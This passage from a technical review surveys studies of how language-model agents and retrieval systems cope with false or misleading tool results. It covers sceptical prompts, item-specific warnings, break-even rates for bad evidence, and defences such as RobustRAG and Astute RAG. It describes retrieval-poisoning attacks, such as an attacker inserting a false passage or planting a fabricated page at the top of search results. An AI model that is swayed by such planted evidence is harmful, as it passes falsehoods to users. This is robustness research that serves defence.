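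Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". The researchers compared several prompts:

- **No evidence:** only the question.
- **Evidence:** the question and the trials.
- **Sceptical:** the same, with instructions to question the plausibility of each claim and lean toward "uncertain" if the evidence seemed weak, contradictory or implausible.

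A fourth prompt told the model that it was an experienced clinician, which made little difference.

Without evidence, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones, so they recognised some of the altered ones as odd. With the trials in the prompt, they mostly answered as if the altered treatments were real. The sceptical prompt made them choose "uncertain" more often, but it barely helped them distinguish altered trials from real ones. Under this prompt, every model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones.

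The researchers had kept only questions with a definite answer, so whenever a model answered "uncertain" about a real treatment, it rejected good evidence. The small gap means that the models either doubted very little or doubted sound trials nearly as often as absurd ones, and both are poor results for the prompt.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from the general willingness to say yes. If a model accepts a share H of sound items and F of false ones, its ability to distinguish them is:

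d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Suppose a model accepts 95% of sound evidence and 60% of false evidence without a warning, and 85% and 36% with one. The warning makes the model accept less evidence of both kinds, but d′ is 1.39 in both cases, so the model is no better at telling false evidence from sound evidence.

Models can differ in this way even without a warning. Zhang and Wang also asked models whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. Claude Opus 5 accepted 13% of the false claims and 47% of the true ones, while Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 35% of the false claims and 94% of the true ones. Gemini had the higher d′ at every distance tested, but Opus would look more reliable in a test with only false claims.

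As with the false health documents, the models may have treated the task as summarising what they were given. That explanation is weaker for the sceptical prompt, which asked about plausibility. Accepting a made-up word is reasonable, since it could be the name of a new drug, but the models accepted toxic substances about as readily.

### Warnings about one piece of evidence

A general warning is the same for every item, so it doesn't identify which one the model should doubt. Someone who can distinguish false evidence from sound evidence can identify it by writing a warning about that particular item.

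Suppose 20% of the evidence is false, and a checker flags 80% of the false items and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 items, it flags 16 false and 8 sound, so 67% of the flagged items are false. Of the 76 unflagged items, 4 are false, or about 5%. But if the checker flags 90% of both kinds, 20% of the flagged items are false, the same share as in the evidence overall, so the flags don't help the model identify false items.

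In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested item-specific warnings on evidence designed to be hard to refute. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 false claims based on real news articles and drafted three supporting comments for each. It then repeatedly reviewed each comment for authenticity and rewrote it in response. One comment supporting a claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt phone networks began as a remark from someone expecting to be offline that day. After three rounds, it was a report of interviews with astronomers on Chilean national television.

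In another call, a model acting as the analyst then wrote a warning for each piece of evidence. It was told to explain how the evidence might change public belief, and to issue a warning if the evidence implied the claim was true. The software placed this text just before the evidence. Other models then rated their belief in the claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The table shows the average ratings for the hardest claims, with evidence from the third round.

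| Model | No evidence | Evidence | Warned by GPT-4.1 | Warned by GPT-5 | Warned by Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Warnings from GPT-4.1 undid 56 to 67% of the increase in belief, those from GPT-5 undid 27 to 35%, and those from Qwen2.5-72B undid 20 to 30%. Belief never returned to its level without the evidence. GPT-4.1 may have done best partly because it had written the false claims and evidence itself, an advantage that a solver's developer wouldn't normally have.

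Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more credulous, but it could still use a warning. After reading the evidence, it rated the hard claims 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. With both reasoning and GPT-4.1's warnings, its rating was the lowest of the four models.

The warnings also assessed the specific claims, in addition to urging caution. For example, in response to a claim that an X-ray of a portrait showed Bonnie Prince Charlie to have been a woman, the analyst wrote that no credible scholarship supported this and that the evidence was probably fabricated. Such assessments may account for much of the warnings' effect.

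Wan and colleagues tested only false claims, so their results don't show how often the analyst would warn about sound evidence. This is a serious concern because sound evidence for a true claim also implies that the claim is true, so an analyst that followed its instructions literally would flag nearly everything, like the checker that flags 90% of both kinds. In practice, the analyst would probably use its own knowledge to decide, making its warnings least reliable where that knowledge was missing.

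Flagging individual items worked less well in the medical study. Mo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible or dangerous evidence, then gave the flags to two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models mentioned the problems more often in their reasoning and chose "uncertain" slightly more often, but they still tended to accept the evidence. Such flags depend on the checker being right and the solver acting on them.

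Wan and colleagues didn't test a general warning on the same evidence. Mo and colleagues tested one, the sceptical prompt, but neither it nor the flags solved the problem, so it remains unclear how much being specific adds. A clearer test would compare a general warning, specific warnings, and specific warnings attached to randomly chosen items. If the random warnings worked just as well, the extra resistance would come from the stronger wording and not from information about which item was suspect.

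### Wording, placement and the ReWOO sentence

The most successful warnings named an alternative to the suspect material. Zhang and Wang's warning directed the models to the image, and Han and colleagues' directed them to their own knowledge. Telling a solver to use "caution" names no alternative, and also requiring an answer "according to provided Evidence" seems to rule out the model's own knowledge. But none of these studies tested the same warning with and without an alternative, so the pattern may have other causes.

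None of these studies tested the same warning both before and after the evidence, either. Zhang and Wang put theirs after the hint, Wan and colleagues put theirs before each item, and Han and colleagues put theirs in the system prompt. Their results can't show which position is best, because the studies also used different models, evidence and wording. Position may well matter, since the order of a false passage and a sound one had a large effect in MisleadQA.

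When Han and colleagues moved the false document out of the message containing the question and into a separate user message, most models followed it 5 to 8 points more often, and one followed it 22 points more often. A developer who moves part of a prompt into a separate message, as NVIDIA did with the plan in its ReWOO template, should therefore test the warning again, even if the warning's wording hasn't changed.

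None of these experiments varied the ReWOO sentence alone. Its stated reason is closest to Shi and colleagues' instruction, which helped a little with irrelevant text and did almost no harm on problems without it. If models respond mainly to that reason, the sentence is probably harmless but gives little protection against false evidence. If they respond mainly to "with caution", the sentence may act more like the sceptical medical prompt and could make a solver doubt sound evidence too.

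## When unreliable evidence is worse than none

Whether a solver gains from rejecting bad evidence depends on its accuracy without any evidence, which most tests don't measure. They compare its accuracy with sound and bad evidence, so they show only that accuracy is lower when the evidence is bad.

Suppose a solver answers 80% of questions correctly with sound evidence and 40% with bad evidence. The bad evidence still helps if the solver would answer only 20% correctly with no evidence, but if it would answer 60% correctly, the developer would do better to turn off tools that return bad evidence. ReWOO's empty-tool test hinted at this kind of harm, but the runs with and without tools used different prompts.

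### One agent with sound, wrong and withheld evidence

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, kept an agent's prompt, tools and settings fixed and changed only what the tools returned. In each of up to eight steps, the ReAct-style agent could search a small Wikipedia-like collection, look up text on a page or give its answer. The search returned the right pages in one condition, paragraphs from the wrong pages in another, and no evidence in the third, where the agent had to rely on its own knowledge.

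The tasks came from HotpotQA and from FEVER, a set of claims that a model has to check against Wikipedia. The table gives F1 out of 100 for HotpotQA and percent accuracy for FEVER.

| Task and model | Right pages | No evidence | Wrong pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
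| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

In every row, the agent scored lower with the wrong pages than with no evidence. GPT-4o scored 52.7 from its own knowledge and lost nearly all of that when given the wrong pages. Llama started at only 2.9 on HotpotQA, so its fall to 0.1 shows little.

The wrong pages, which Zhang and colleagues call misleading, were presumably mostly accurate text about something the agent hadn't asked for. That makes them irrelevant evidence without the answer, and irrelevant text usually hurts a model's performance far less than this. A likely explanation is that the agents kept searching. With the wrong pages, GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average, so many runs probably reached the limit. Getting readable pages gives an agent a reason to try another query, whereas an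 agent that gets nothing back can soon give up and answer from memory.

The FEVER results fit this explanation. Random guessing among the dataset's three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information) would be right at least a third of the time, but the agents were right only 11.0% and 3.1% of the time. They probably often ran out of steps or answered that there was not enough information, which is a sensible answer when the pages are useless.

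A solver can't search again, so it can't run out of steps this way. The same pages might harm a solver less than they harmed these agents.

### Plausible pages, a second chance and a faulty calculator

Wrong pages that were closer to the question did slightly less harm. HotpotQA supplies each question with distractors, which are pages on related subjects that don't help to answer it. When the search could return only distractors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still less than half of its 22.3 without evidence. The pattern also held with a stronger search engine that could return the supporting pages directly, so a weak search engine doesn't explain it. The score with sound evidence rose to 54.9, but the scores without evidence and with wrong pages barely moved, at 22.6 and 4.8.

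The agent largely recovered when only the first search returned a distractor and later searches worked normally. Qwen scored 39.1 in that case, well above its score without evidence. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that corrupting only the first result did much of the total damage to Qwen, while GPT-4o withstood it. The two findings on Qwen are hard to reconcile, because in the first analysis one bad result lowered its score by 5.7 points and persistent corruption lowered it by 40.1. The analyses measured success differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

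A planner-solver run has less opportunity to recover from a mistake, because one wrong result can spoil the later queries, as in the run about the 1989 comic book.

Writing a plan first didn't protect the agents from corrupted evidence. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote a short plan before entering the same loop, it scored 47.8 with the right pages, 16.5 with no evidence and 0.2 with corrupted evidence. Llama scored 40.0, 0.7 and 0.0 in the same three conditions. These agents still saw each result before choosing the next action, so this wasn't a test of up-front planning.

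A small trial with a calculator produced the same ordering. On 100 school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B answered 83% correctly with a working calculator, 52% without its results and 14% with a faulty one. The faulty calculator shifted whole-number results by about 10%, and by at least 1, and it gave the same wrong value whenever the agent repeated a calculation. For Rebecca's hours, it might have returned 62 instead of 56 for 2 × 37 − 18, and 62 again on a second try. Unlike the wrong pages, the faulty calculator's results are misleading in the strict sense, and the model could have caught many of the errors by doing the arithmetic itself.

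### How much bad evidence makes tools a liability

These scores give a rough estimate of how often evidence can be bad before an agent would do better without it. Let G be the score with good evidence, B the score with bad evidence and N the score with none. If a share q of the questions come with bad evidence and the rest with good evidence, the average score is:

(1 − q) × G + q × B

This equals N when:

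q = (G − N)/(G − B)

For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, the break-even share of questions with bad evidence is (44.8 − 22.3)/(44.8 − 4.7) = 22.5/40.1, or about 56%. If a larger share came with evidence as bad as the wrong pages, the agent would score higher with no evidence.

| Task and model | Break-even share of bad evidence |
| --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 93% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 56% |
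| School maths with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 45% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 23% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 21% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model on HotpotQA in every condition except wrong pages, but it had the lowest break-even rate. Good evidence raises its accuracy by only 13.1 points, because it already answers many of the questions correctly without evidence, while bad evidence can lower it by 49.9 points. A model that answers more questions correctly on its own therefore needs more reliable tools to justify using them, unless bad evidence also lowers its accuracy less.

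The calculation assumes that the evidence for each question is either all good or all bad, and that bad evidence is no more common on hard questions than on easy ones. Mixed evidence can be much less harmful. If every question came with one distractor followed by sound results, Qwen would score 39.1 and still benefit from the tools. When B is higher than N, no amount of bad evidence makes using the tools worse than not using them.

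### Why scepticism recovered so little

Zhang and colleagues tried two simple repairs on HotpotQA at corruption rates of 30, 50 and 70%. The first was a sceptical prompt, which warned the agent that tool feedback might be unreliable. The second was a re-query check, in which software fetched two results for each query and accepted the result if the two shared at least half of their combined distinct words. Otherwise, it reported to the agent that the search had found nothing. The table gives the change in F1.

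| Repair and model | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical prompt, Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Sceptical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Re-query check, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Re-query check, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

When every result was wrong, ignoring the results would have recovered less than half of the lost points. Qwen lost 40.1 points. If it had answered from its own knowledge instead, it would have scored 22.3, recovering 17.6 points, or 44% of the loss. Llama could have recovered only 2.8 of its 39.0 lost points this way. The warning raised Llama's score by as much as 4.6 points, so ignoring wrong results can't explain the whole gain. Some results were still correct at the corruption rates where the warning produced these gains, and a warned agent may have searched again until it got one.

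The agents also expressed doubt without acting on it. In Qwen's runs, more hedging at the first step was associated with failure rather than recovery. The doubt didn't necessarily cause the failures. A ReAct agent writes its first thought before it has seen any result, so early hedging may partly reflect how hard the question is for the model.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* provides clearer evidence. It examined the written reasoning of two Qwen3 models after a code-running tool had returned a wrong number. In runs where the models gave the tool's wrong number as their answer, their reasoning had already mentioned a conflict 88 to 96% of the time and the correct value 64 to 73%.

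### A check that never accepted bad evidence

The re-query check accepted no corrupted results at any of the three rates in Qwen's runs. But it raised Qwen's score by at most 5.9 points and lowered Llama's every time.

Part of the reason is that the check also threw away sound results. It accepted 51% of results at 30% corruption (527 of 1,043), 23% at 50% (257 of 1,106) and 8% at 70% (106 of 1,279). The chance that two independent results are both sound is close to these rates, at 49% (0.7²), 25% (0.5²) and 9% (0.3²), so the check seems to have passed a result only when both copies were sound. At 70% corruption, 30% of single results would have been sound, but the agent received only 8%.

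The perfect record also depended on the corruption being random, because two wrong pages picked independently rarely share half their words. A search engine that returned the same false page twice would pass the check, and so would the faulty calculator, which repeated its answers.

After the check rejected a result, the outcome depended on what the model could answer alone. Zhang and colleagues split the 300 HotpotQA questions in several ways, including by whether Qwen answered correctly in the no-evidence condition and whether it answered correctly when asked directly with no tools. The table shows how the check changed the percentage of successful answers in each group.

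| Corruption | Right without evidence (60 questions) | Wrong without evidence (240) | Right when asked directly (73) | Wrong when asked directly (227) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | +11.7 | −2.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +26.7 | −2.9 | +20.5 | −2.6 |
| 70% | +50.0 | −5.4 | +27.4 | −1.3 |

At 70% corruption, the check added 30 correct answers among the 60 questions that Qwen could answer without evidence and lost 13 among the other 240. The net gain was 17 answers, or 5.7 points, despite the large benefit on the smaller group.

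Splitting the questions by their results in the no-evidence runs somewhat exaggerates the benefit. Rejecting a result puts the agent in almost the same situation as those runs, so an agent that succeeds in them will almost always succeed with the check. The split by direct questioning avoids most of this problem and still shows a gain of 27.4 points. The losses on the other questions are small enough to be mostly chance, and the results didn't consistently meet the statistical threshold set in advance. The benefit on questions the model can answer alone is therefore well supported, but the harm on the rest is less certain.

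### One false page at the top of the results

The corruption in these tests was random and often persistent. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) instead added a single false page to an otherwise sound collection. They had GPT-5 write 15,476 web articles about four fictional worlds, then placed the false page at the top of the agent's first list of search results. The agent could search again and read other articles for up to 100 rounds.

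One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law on autonomous agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false page gave $8.7 million, cited a made-up review and called the correct figure a common mistake.

| Model | Accuracy without the false page (%) | With the false page (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
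| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| o4-mini | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| o1-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The conflicting evidence barely changed how much the agents searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the false page and 6.45 without it. In the example, GPT-4o ran one search, read the false page and answered $8.7 million with a stated confidence of 90%. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the same wrong figure. Across the models that could do the task, stated confidence stayed high even though accuracy fell sharply.

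People who used the same search tool on 50 of the questions were right 98% of the time without the false page and 93% with it, so the questions were answerable. Memory may have helped them a little, since they answered each question under both conditions.

The agents' prompt already included the warning "Be skeptical: not every source is reliable" and advice to compare several sources. Their performance still collapsed, though we can't tell how much worse they would have done without the warning.

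The false page reduced GPT-5's accuracy to 18.2%, but a model without evidence would probably score close to zero. Shah and Ozgur had removed every question that GPT-5 answered correctly in at least two of four tries without tools, and the rest concerned invented facts.

The comparison changes if a wrong answer loses a point and an abstention scores zero, as in the example of the town's mayor. If every incorrect reply counts as a wrong answer, GPT-5 averages 0.651 − 0.349 = 0.30 without the false page and 0.182 − 0.818 = −0.64 with it. An agent that always abstains has N = 0, which gives a threshold of about 32% in the break-even formula. If more than that share of its questions came with such a page, GPT-5 would score higher by abstaining on every question. A few of the incorrect replies were abstentions, so the true threshold is somewhat higher.

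### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues used old models, as did Shah and Ozgur. Newer models contain more knowledge, so they score higher without evidence, and they may also handle conflicts better.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, several newer than Zhang's, on tasks with faults in the tool results or the user's instructions. Scores fell by 20.8% on average. On search questions with faulty tool results, GPT-5.2 dropped from 0.49 to 0.37 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with reasoning turned on, from 0.35 to 0.29. Models that reasoned before answering were no more robust overall, and failed tool calls lowered scores more than incomplete or redundant results did. The benchmark has no condition without evidence, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would have scored more than 0.37 without searching.

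*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* does include that comparison, in a small test of four stronger models. Each model answered 90 factual questions without tools and then again with a web search. Software had rewritten the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as the name of a former officeholder. The last two columns count only cases where the wrong answer reached the model.

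| Model | Correct without tools (%) | Adopted the wrong answer (%) | Adopted it after answering correctly without tools (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0 | 48.9 | 34.9 |

With the altered search results, these models changed more than a third of the answers they had right on their own. The search could seldom have corrected their wrong answers, because the software had also removed the right answers from the results, so all four models would probably have done better without it. The test had only 90 questions, and the differences between the models are too small to interpret. These models seem to hold up much better than GPT-4o, which lost nearly all its correct answers in Zhang's test, but the kinds of bad evidence were too different for a direct comparison.

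Newer models can still lose most of their accuracy when one document directly states a false answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents on 100 invented business questions, such as which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine several records to work out each answer. Adding one false report per question that stated a wrong answer, such as the name of the wrong supplier, cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7% to 1.0%.

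GPT-5.4 searched less with the false report, averaging 4.5 searches compared with 7.1 without it. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised its correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised them to 67, but a developer could write those instructions only if they knew what kind of falsehood to expect.

In a run without any searching, where the prompt contained all the records along with the false report, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. A solver with complete evidence may therefore cope well with one false result. In the search runs with the false report, though, the agent had collected a complete set of records for only 16 questions.

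### Smaller faults

Persistently corrupting every search result is a severe test, and milder faults can do much less harm. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added true documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 at most. Most agents would still be better off with their tools after losses of that size, as long as sound evidence normally raises their accuracy by more than they lose.

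However, a small edit can be enough when it changes the answer itself. In another test from *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a report from another model, much as a solver uses a worker's output. Their average accuracy was 99.2% with a sound report and 40.3% with no report. When one decisive sentence in the report was replaced with one supporting a wrong option, the models chose that option 94.7% of the time, so at most 5.3% of their answers were correct. The break-even rate is (99.2 − 40.3)/(99.2 − 5.3), or about 63%. It is this high because the models knew little about the documents and gained a lot from sound reports.

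Misleading evidence written by real people can also be worse than none. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) tested fact-checking systems on real, misleading Reddit posts. It reports that every system did best with no retrieved documents, even compared with ordinary retrieval. With only the misleading posts, every model scored below 50% on a task with two possible answers.

### When the prompt rules out the fallback

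Some losses in accuracy that look like misplaced trust come from the instructions. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise reply that there was not enough information. The model answered 77.6% of questions correctly with retrieved passages, but abstained on every question with irrelevant ones. When asked to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly. It therefore scored zero with irrelevant passages because the instruction forbade it from using that knowledge, not because the passages confused it.

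A similar loss occurs in newer models. In *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system of research agents, adding five retrieved abstracts to the prompt lowered accuracy by 21.1 percentage points for Qwen3.6 and 17.6 for Qwen3.8. When the abstracts lacked the requested value, the Qwen models tended to abstain instead of answering from memory. Accuracy fell by 30.6 points for gpt-oss-20b, mainly because it ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

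Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by using one prompt in all three conditions. The agent format also seems to have done little to stop Qwen2.5-7B from using what it knew, since the model answered 60 of the 300 questions correctly as an agent without evidence and 73 when asked directly. The format may have mattered more for Llama, which scored only 2.9 without evidence.

The published solver prompt requires answers to be based on the evidence, which may have the same effect. Whether a developer should remove that requirement depends on how accurate the model is without evidence. With the same penalty for wrong answers, Fasolino's model would average 0.837 − 0.163 = 0.67 without evidence, so letting it answer is clearly better than having it abstain. Qwen2.5-7B was right on only 20% of its HotpotQA questions without evidence. If it answered all the others wrongly, it would average −0.6,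 and abstaining would be better.

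## Ways to check evidence before answering

The difficulty in choosing between the evidence and the fallback is identifying which results are bad. The solver has to compare each result with something else, such as the question, other passages, its own knowledge or the results of a new search. This check fails when the other material is missing or contains the same mistake.

### The question's own requirements

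The easiest check is to compare the evidence with the question. In the problem about Rebecca's hours, for example, the three figures have to add up to 157. Few search questions contain a total, but most include conditions that the answer must meet. The answer to the comic-book question must be a comic from 1989 whose film version featured Jon Polito, so a solver could look for evidence of the date, the film and the actor separately.

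*ReTAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into a system that answers questions about the positions of objects in videos. The model first answers from the video alone and lists what the question requires, such as identifying three objects and working out the direction from one to another. It marks each requirement as supported or unresolved and cites its evidence for the supported ones. If all are supported, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, it plans tool calls for the unresolved requirements only.

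On one benchmark, the full system raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 48.8 to 53.8 and GPT-5.5's from 61.0 to 62.4. The model's own list was useful for deciding when to use tools. Forcing a model to use tools on questions it had marked as fully supported lowered the scores of all three models tested, as did withholding tools on the remaining questions.

This check fails if the model marks a requirement as supported when it isn't, because the system then stops too early. It also can't catch a wrong answer that meets every condition, as "Anne Archer" does in the altered passage about Tami Lynn's song.

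### A vote among passages

Another option is to compare passages with one another. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RobustRAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved passages. The model answers the question from each passage separately and replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help, so a false passage can spoil only one of the answers.

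For multiple-choice questions, software selects the most common answer. For other questions, it extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. Matching by keyword lets "Tami Lynn" and "the singer was Tami Lynn" count as the same answer. The model then answers from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again.

Suppose a search returns five passages about the song:

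| Passages | Votes for Tami Lynn | Votes for Anne Archer | "I don't know" | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four sound, one false | 4 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| One sound, one false, three irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
| Two sound, three copies of one false page | 2 | 3 | 0 | Wrong |

In the first case, the sound passages put Lynn four votes ahead, and a single false passage can add only one vote for a rival, so its wording doesn't affect the result. In the second case, only one passage contains the correct answer, so one false passage creates a tie. In the third case, the false answer wins because the page containing it was copied.

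A developer would have to adjust the keyword version to use it with so few passages. Xiang and colleagues used ten. For short answers, they kept any keyword that appeared in at least three answers or in at least 20% of them, whichever was lower. With five answers, 20% is one answer, so "Anne Archer" would be kept in all three cases. The final call receives the keywords in alphabetical order without their counts, so the prompt wouldn't show that Lynn had won by four votes to one.

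On 100 questions about recent news, with ten passages per question, Mistral-7B scored 69% with ordinary retrieval, but only 16% after an attacker added one false passage. With keyword voting, it scored 71% without the false passage and 72% with it. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that no single added passage, whatever it contained, would make the answer wrong. Across several tasks, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

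### Questions that need more than one passage

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, retested RobustRAG alongside newer methods. They used ten passages per question, one of them false in the attacked condition. The table shows the percentage of questions Mistral-7B answered correctly, out of 100 from each dataset.

| Method | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, one false | HotpotQA, no attack | HotpotQA, one false |
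| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary retrieval | 71 | 53 | 73 | 38 |
| RobustRAG | 64 | 69 | 57 | 57 |
| InstructRAG | 72 | 54 | 71 | 43 |
| Astute RAG | 69 | 70 | 68 | 67 |
| RAGSentinel | 69 | 63 | 68 | 63 |

RobustRAG helped when a passage was false, but it lowered the HotpotQA score by 16 points when no passage was false. Many HotpotQA questions need facts from two passages, and each RobustRAG call includes only one. RobustRAG was also the slowest method, taking 3.62 seconds per HotpotQA question, compared with 0.49 seconds for ordinary retrieval.

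RAGSentinel, the researchers' own method, checks passages without generating an answer from each one. It adds each passage to the question, runs the text through a small separate model and measures how the passage changes the model's internal state. It then discards the passages whose effects differ most from the majority's. This took 1.16 seconds per HotpotQA question. The method still depends on most passages being sound, and when five of the ten passages were false, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 31%.

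Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a question that needs several passages into simpler questions and voting on the answer to each. This would suit a planner-solver system, since the planner already splits the question. But each step usually returns only one result, so the planner would have to request more to vote on, for example by sending the same query to three sources.

The vote also has to happen before the software puts the result into the next query. In the comic-book run, once step 2 had returned *The Rocketeer*, five lookups in the later steps could all have returned "Dave Stevens". Getting three results per step would take about three times as many worker calls, although the solver's prompt need not grow if it receives only the winner. Requiring full agreement can also discard many sound results, as the re-query check did.

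Counting votes also ignores sources that don't mention the answer. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) gives an example in which each source makes a claim 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The claim starts with a 20% chance of being true. If two of three sources make it, its probability rises to 39%. If two of six do, it falls to about 0.1%, because four sources could have made the claim and didn't. The claim gets two votes in both cases. This reasoning applies only when silence is informative. For example, a football report that doesn't mention a soul singer isn't evidence against a claim about the singer.

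### Votes that are not independent

The third case in the table of votes, where three pages copy one source, is a serious problem because people often take agreement as confirmation. Suppose each of five passages has a 20% chance of being false, and all false passages name the same wrong singer. If the errors are independent, the wrong singer wins a majority 5.8% of the time. If all five passages copy one source, the wrong singer wins 20% of the time, the same as with a single passage.

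Most real cases fall somewhere in between. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of n voters is worth when the correlation between their votes is γ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Five passages with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. As a group grows, the equivalent number of independent members approaches 1/γ, where γ is the correlation, so a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent voters.

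Using several models as workers or judges can add little independent evidence, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) reports a study by Kohli in which nine models from seven families judged whether one text followed from another. Their nine votes together provided about as much information as two independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

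Votes from several models aren't independent either when the models read the same evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had five agents read the same social media posts and judge claims that the posts didn't establish. A majority vote accepted more than half of these claims, and so did a judge model that reviewed the posts and the agents' reports.

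Kawada and Kellis found that most of their models gave exact repeats much less weight than new messages. Developers can't rely on this, because a repeated table swayed every model in the test with conflicting tables about fictional subjects. A repeated claim is also harder to recognise when it is reworded. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites research from 2003 on networks that exchange estimates, where an estimate can return to its origin as part of another estimate and get counted twice.

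### The model's own knowledge

When the passages are few or mostly bad, the model's own knowledge can serve as another source. Setiawan's two checks in GRAB-RAG use it, but they make the system abstain whenever that knowledge and the passages disagree. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead allows the answer to come from either source.

First, the model writes a passage from memory, unless it has nothing reliable to add. It then receives this passage together with the retrieved ones, each labelled with its source. It groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops the irrelevant ones. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and chooses one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists what the model should consider when choosing, including the source, how many passages agree, how thorough they are and the model's own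 confidence.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage wrongly named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved document was grouped with it. Four other documents supported Jason Lee. The model gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and chose Lee.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 54.5% of questions correctly without retrieved passages, 55.5% with ordinary retrieval and 61.7% with Astute RAG. Both retrieval methods used ten passages from Google for each question. When only one of the first two methods was right, it was the model's own answer 47.4% of the time. Always trusting the same method would therefore have been right in about half of these cases, while Astute RAG chose correctly in about 80%. When all five passages in a prompt were unhelpful, ordinary retrieval scored more than 50 points below the model without passages, while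 Astute RAG came close to the model's score without passages.

Wang and colleagues report that the method used less than 5% more tokens than ordinary retrieval. In Quan and colleagues' test, however, it took 2.13 seconds per HotpotQA question instead of 0.49, perhaps because the model has to write out its passage and comparison, and models generate text more slowly than they read it. That test used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to the strongest current models, which know more. That extra knowledge should help this method in particular.

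Astute RAG can't help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or has the same error in its memory as the evidence does. A model that picked *The Rocketeer* as a worker might well write a passage from memory supporting that choice when it acts as the solver.

### Relevance

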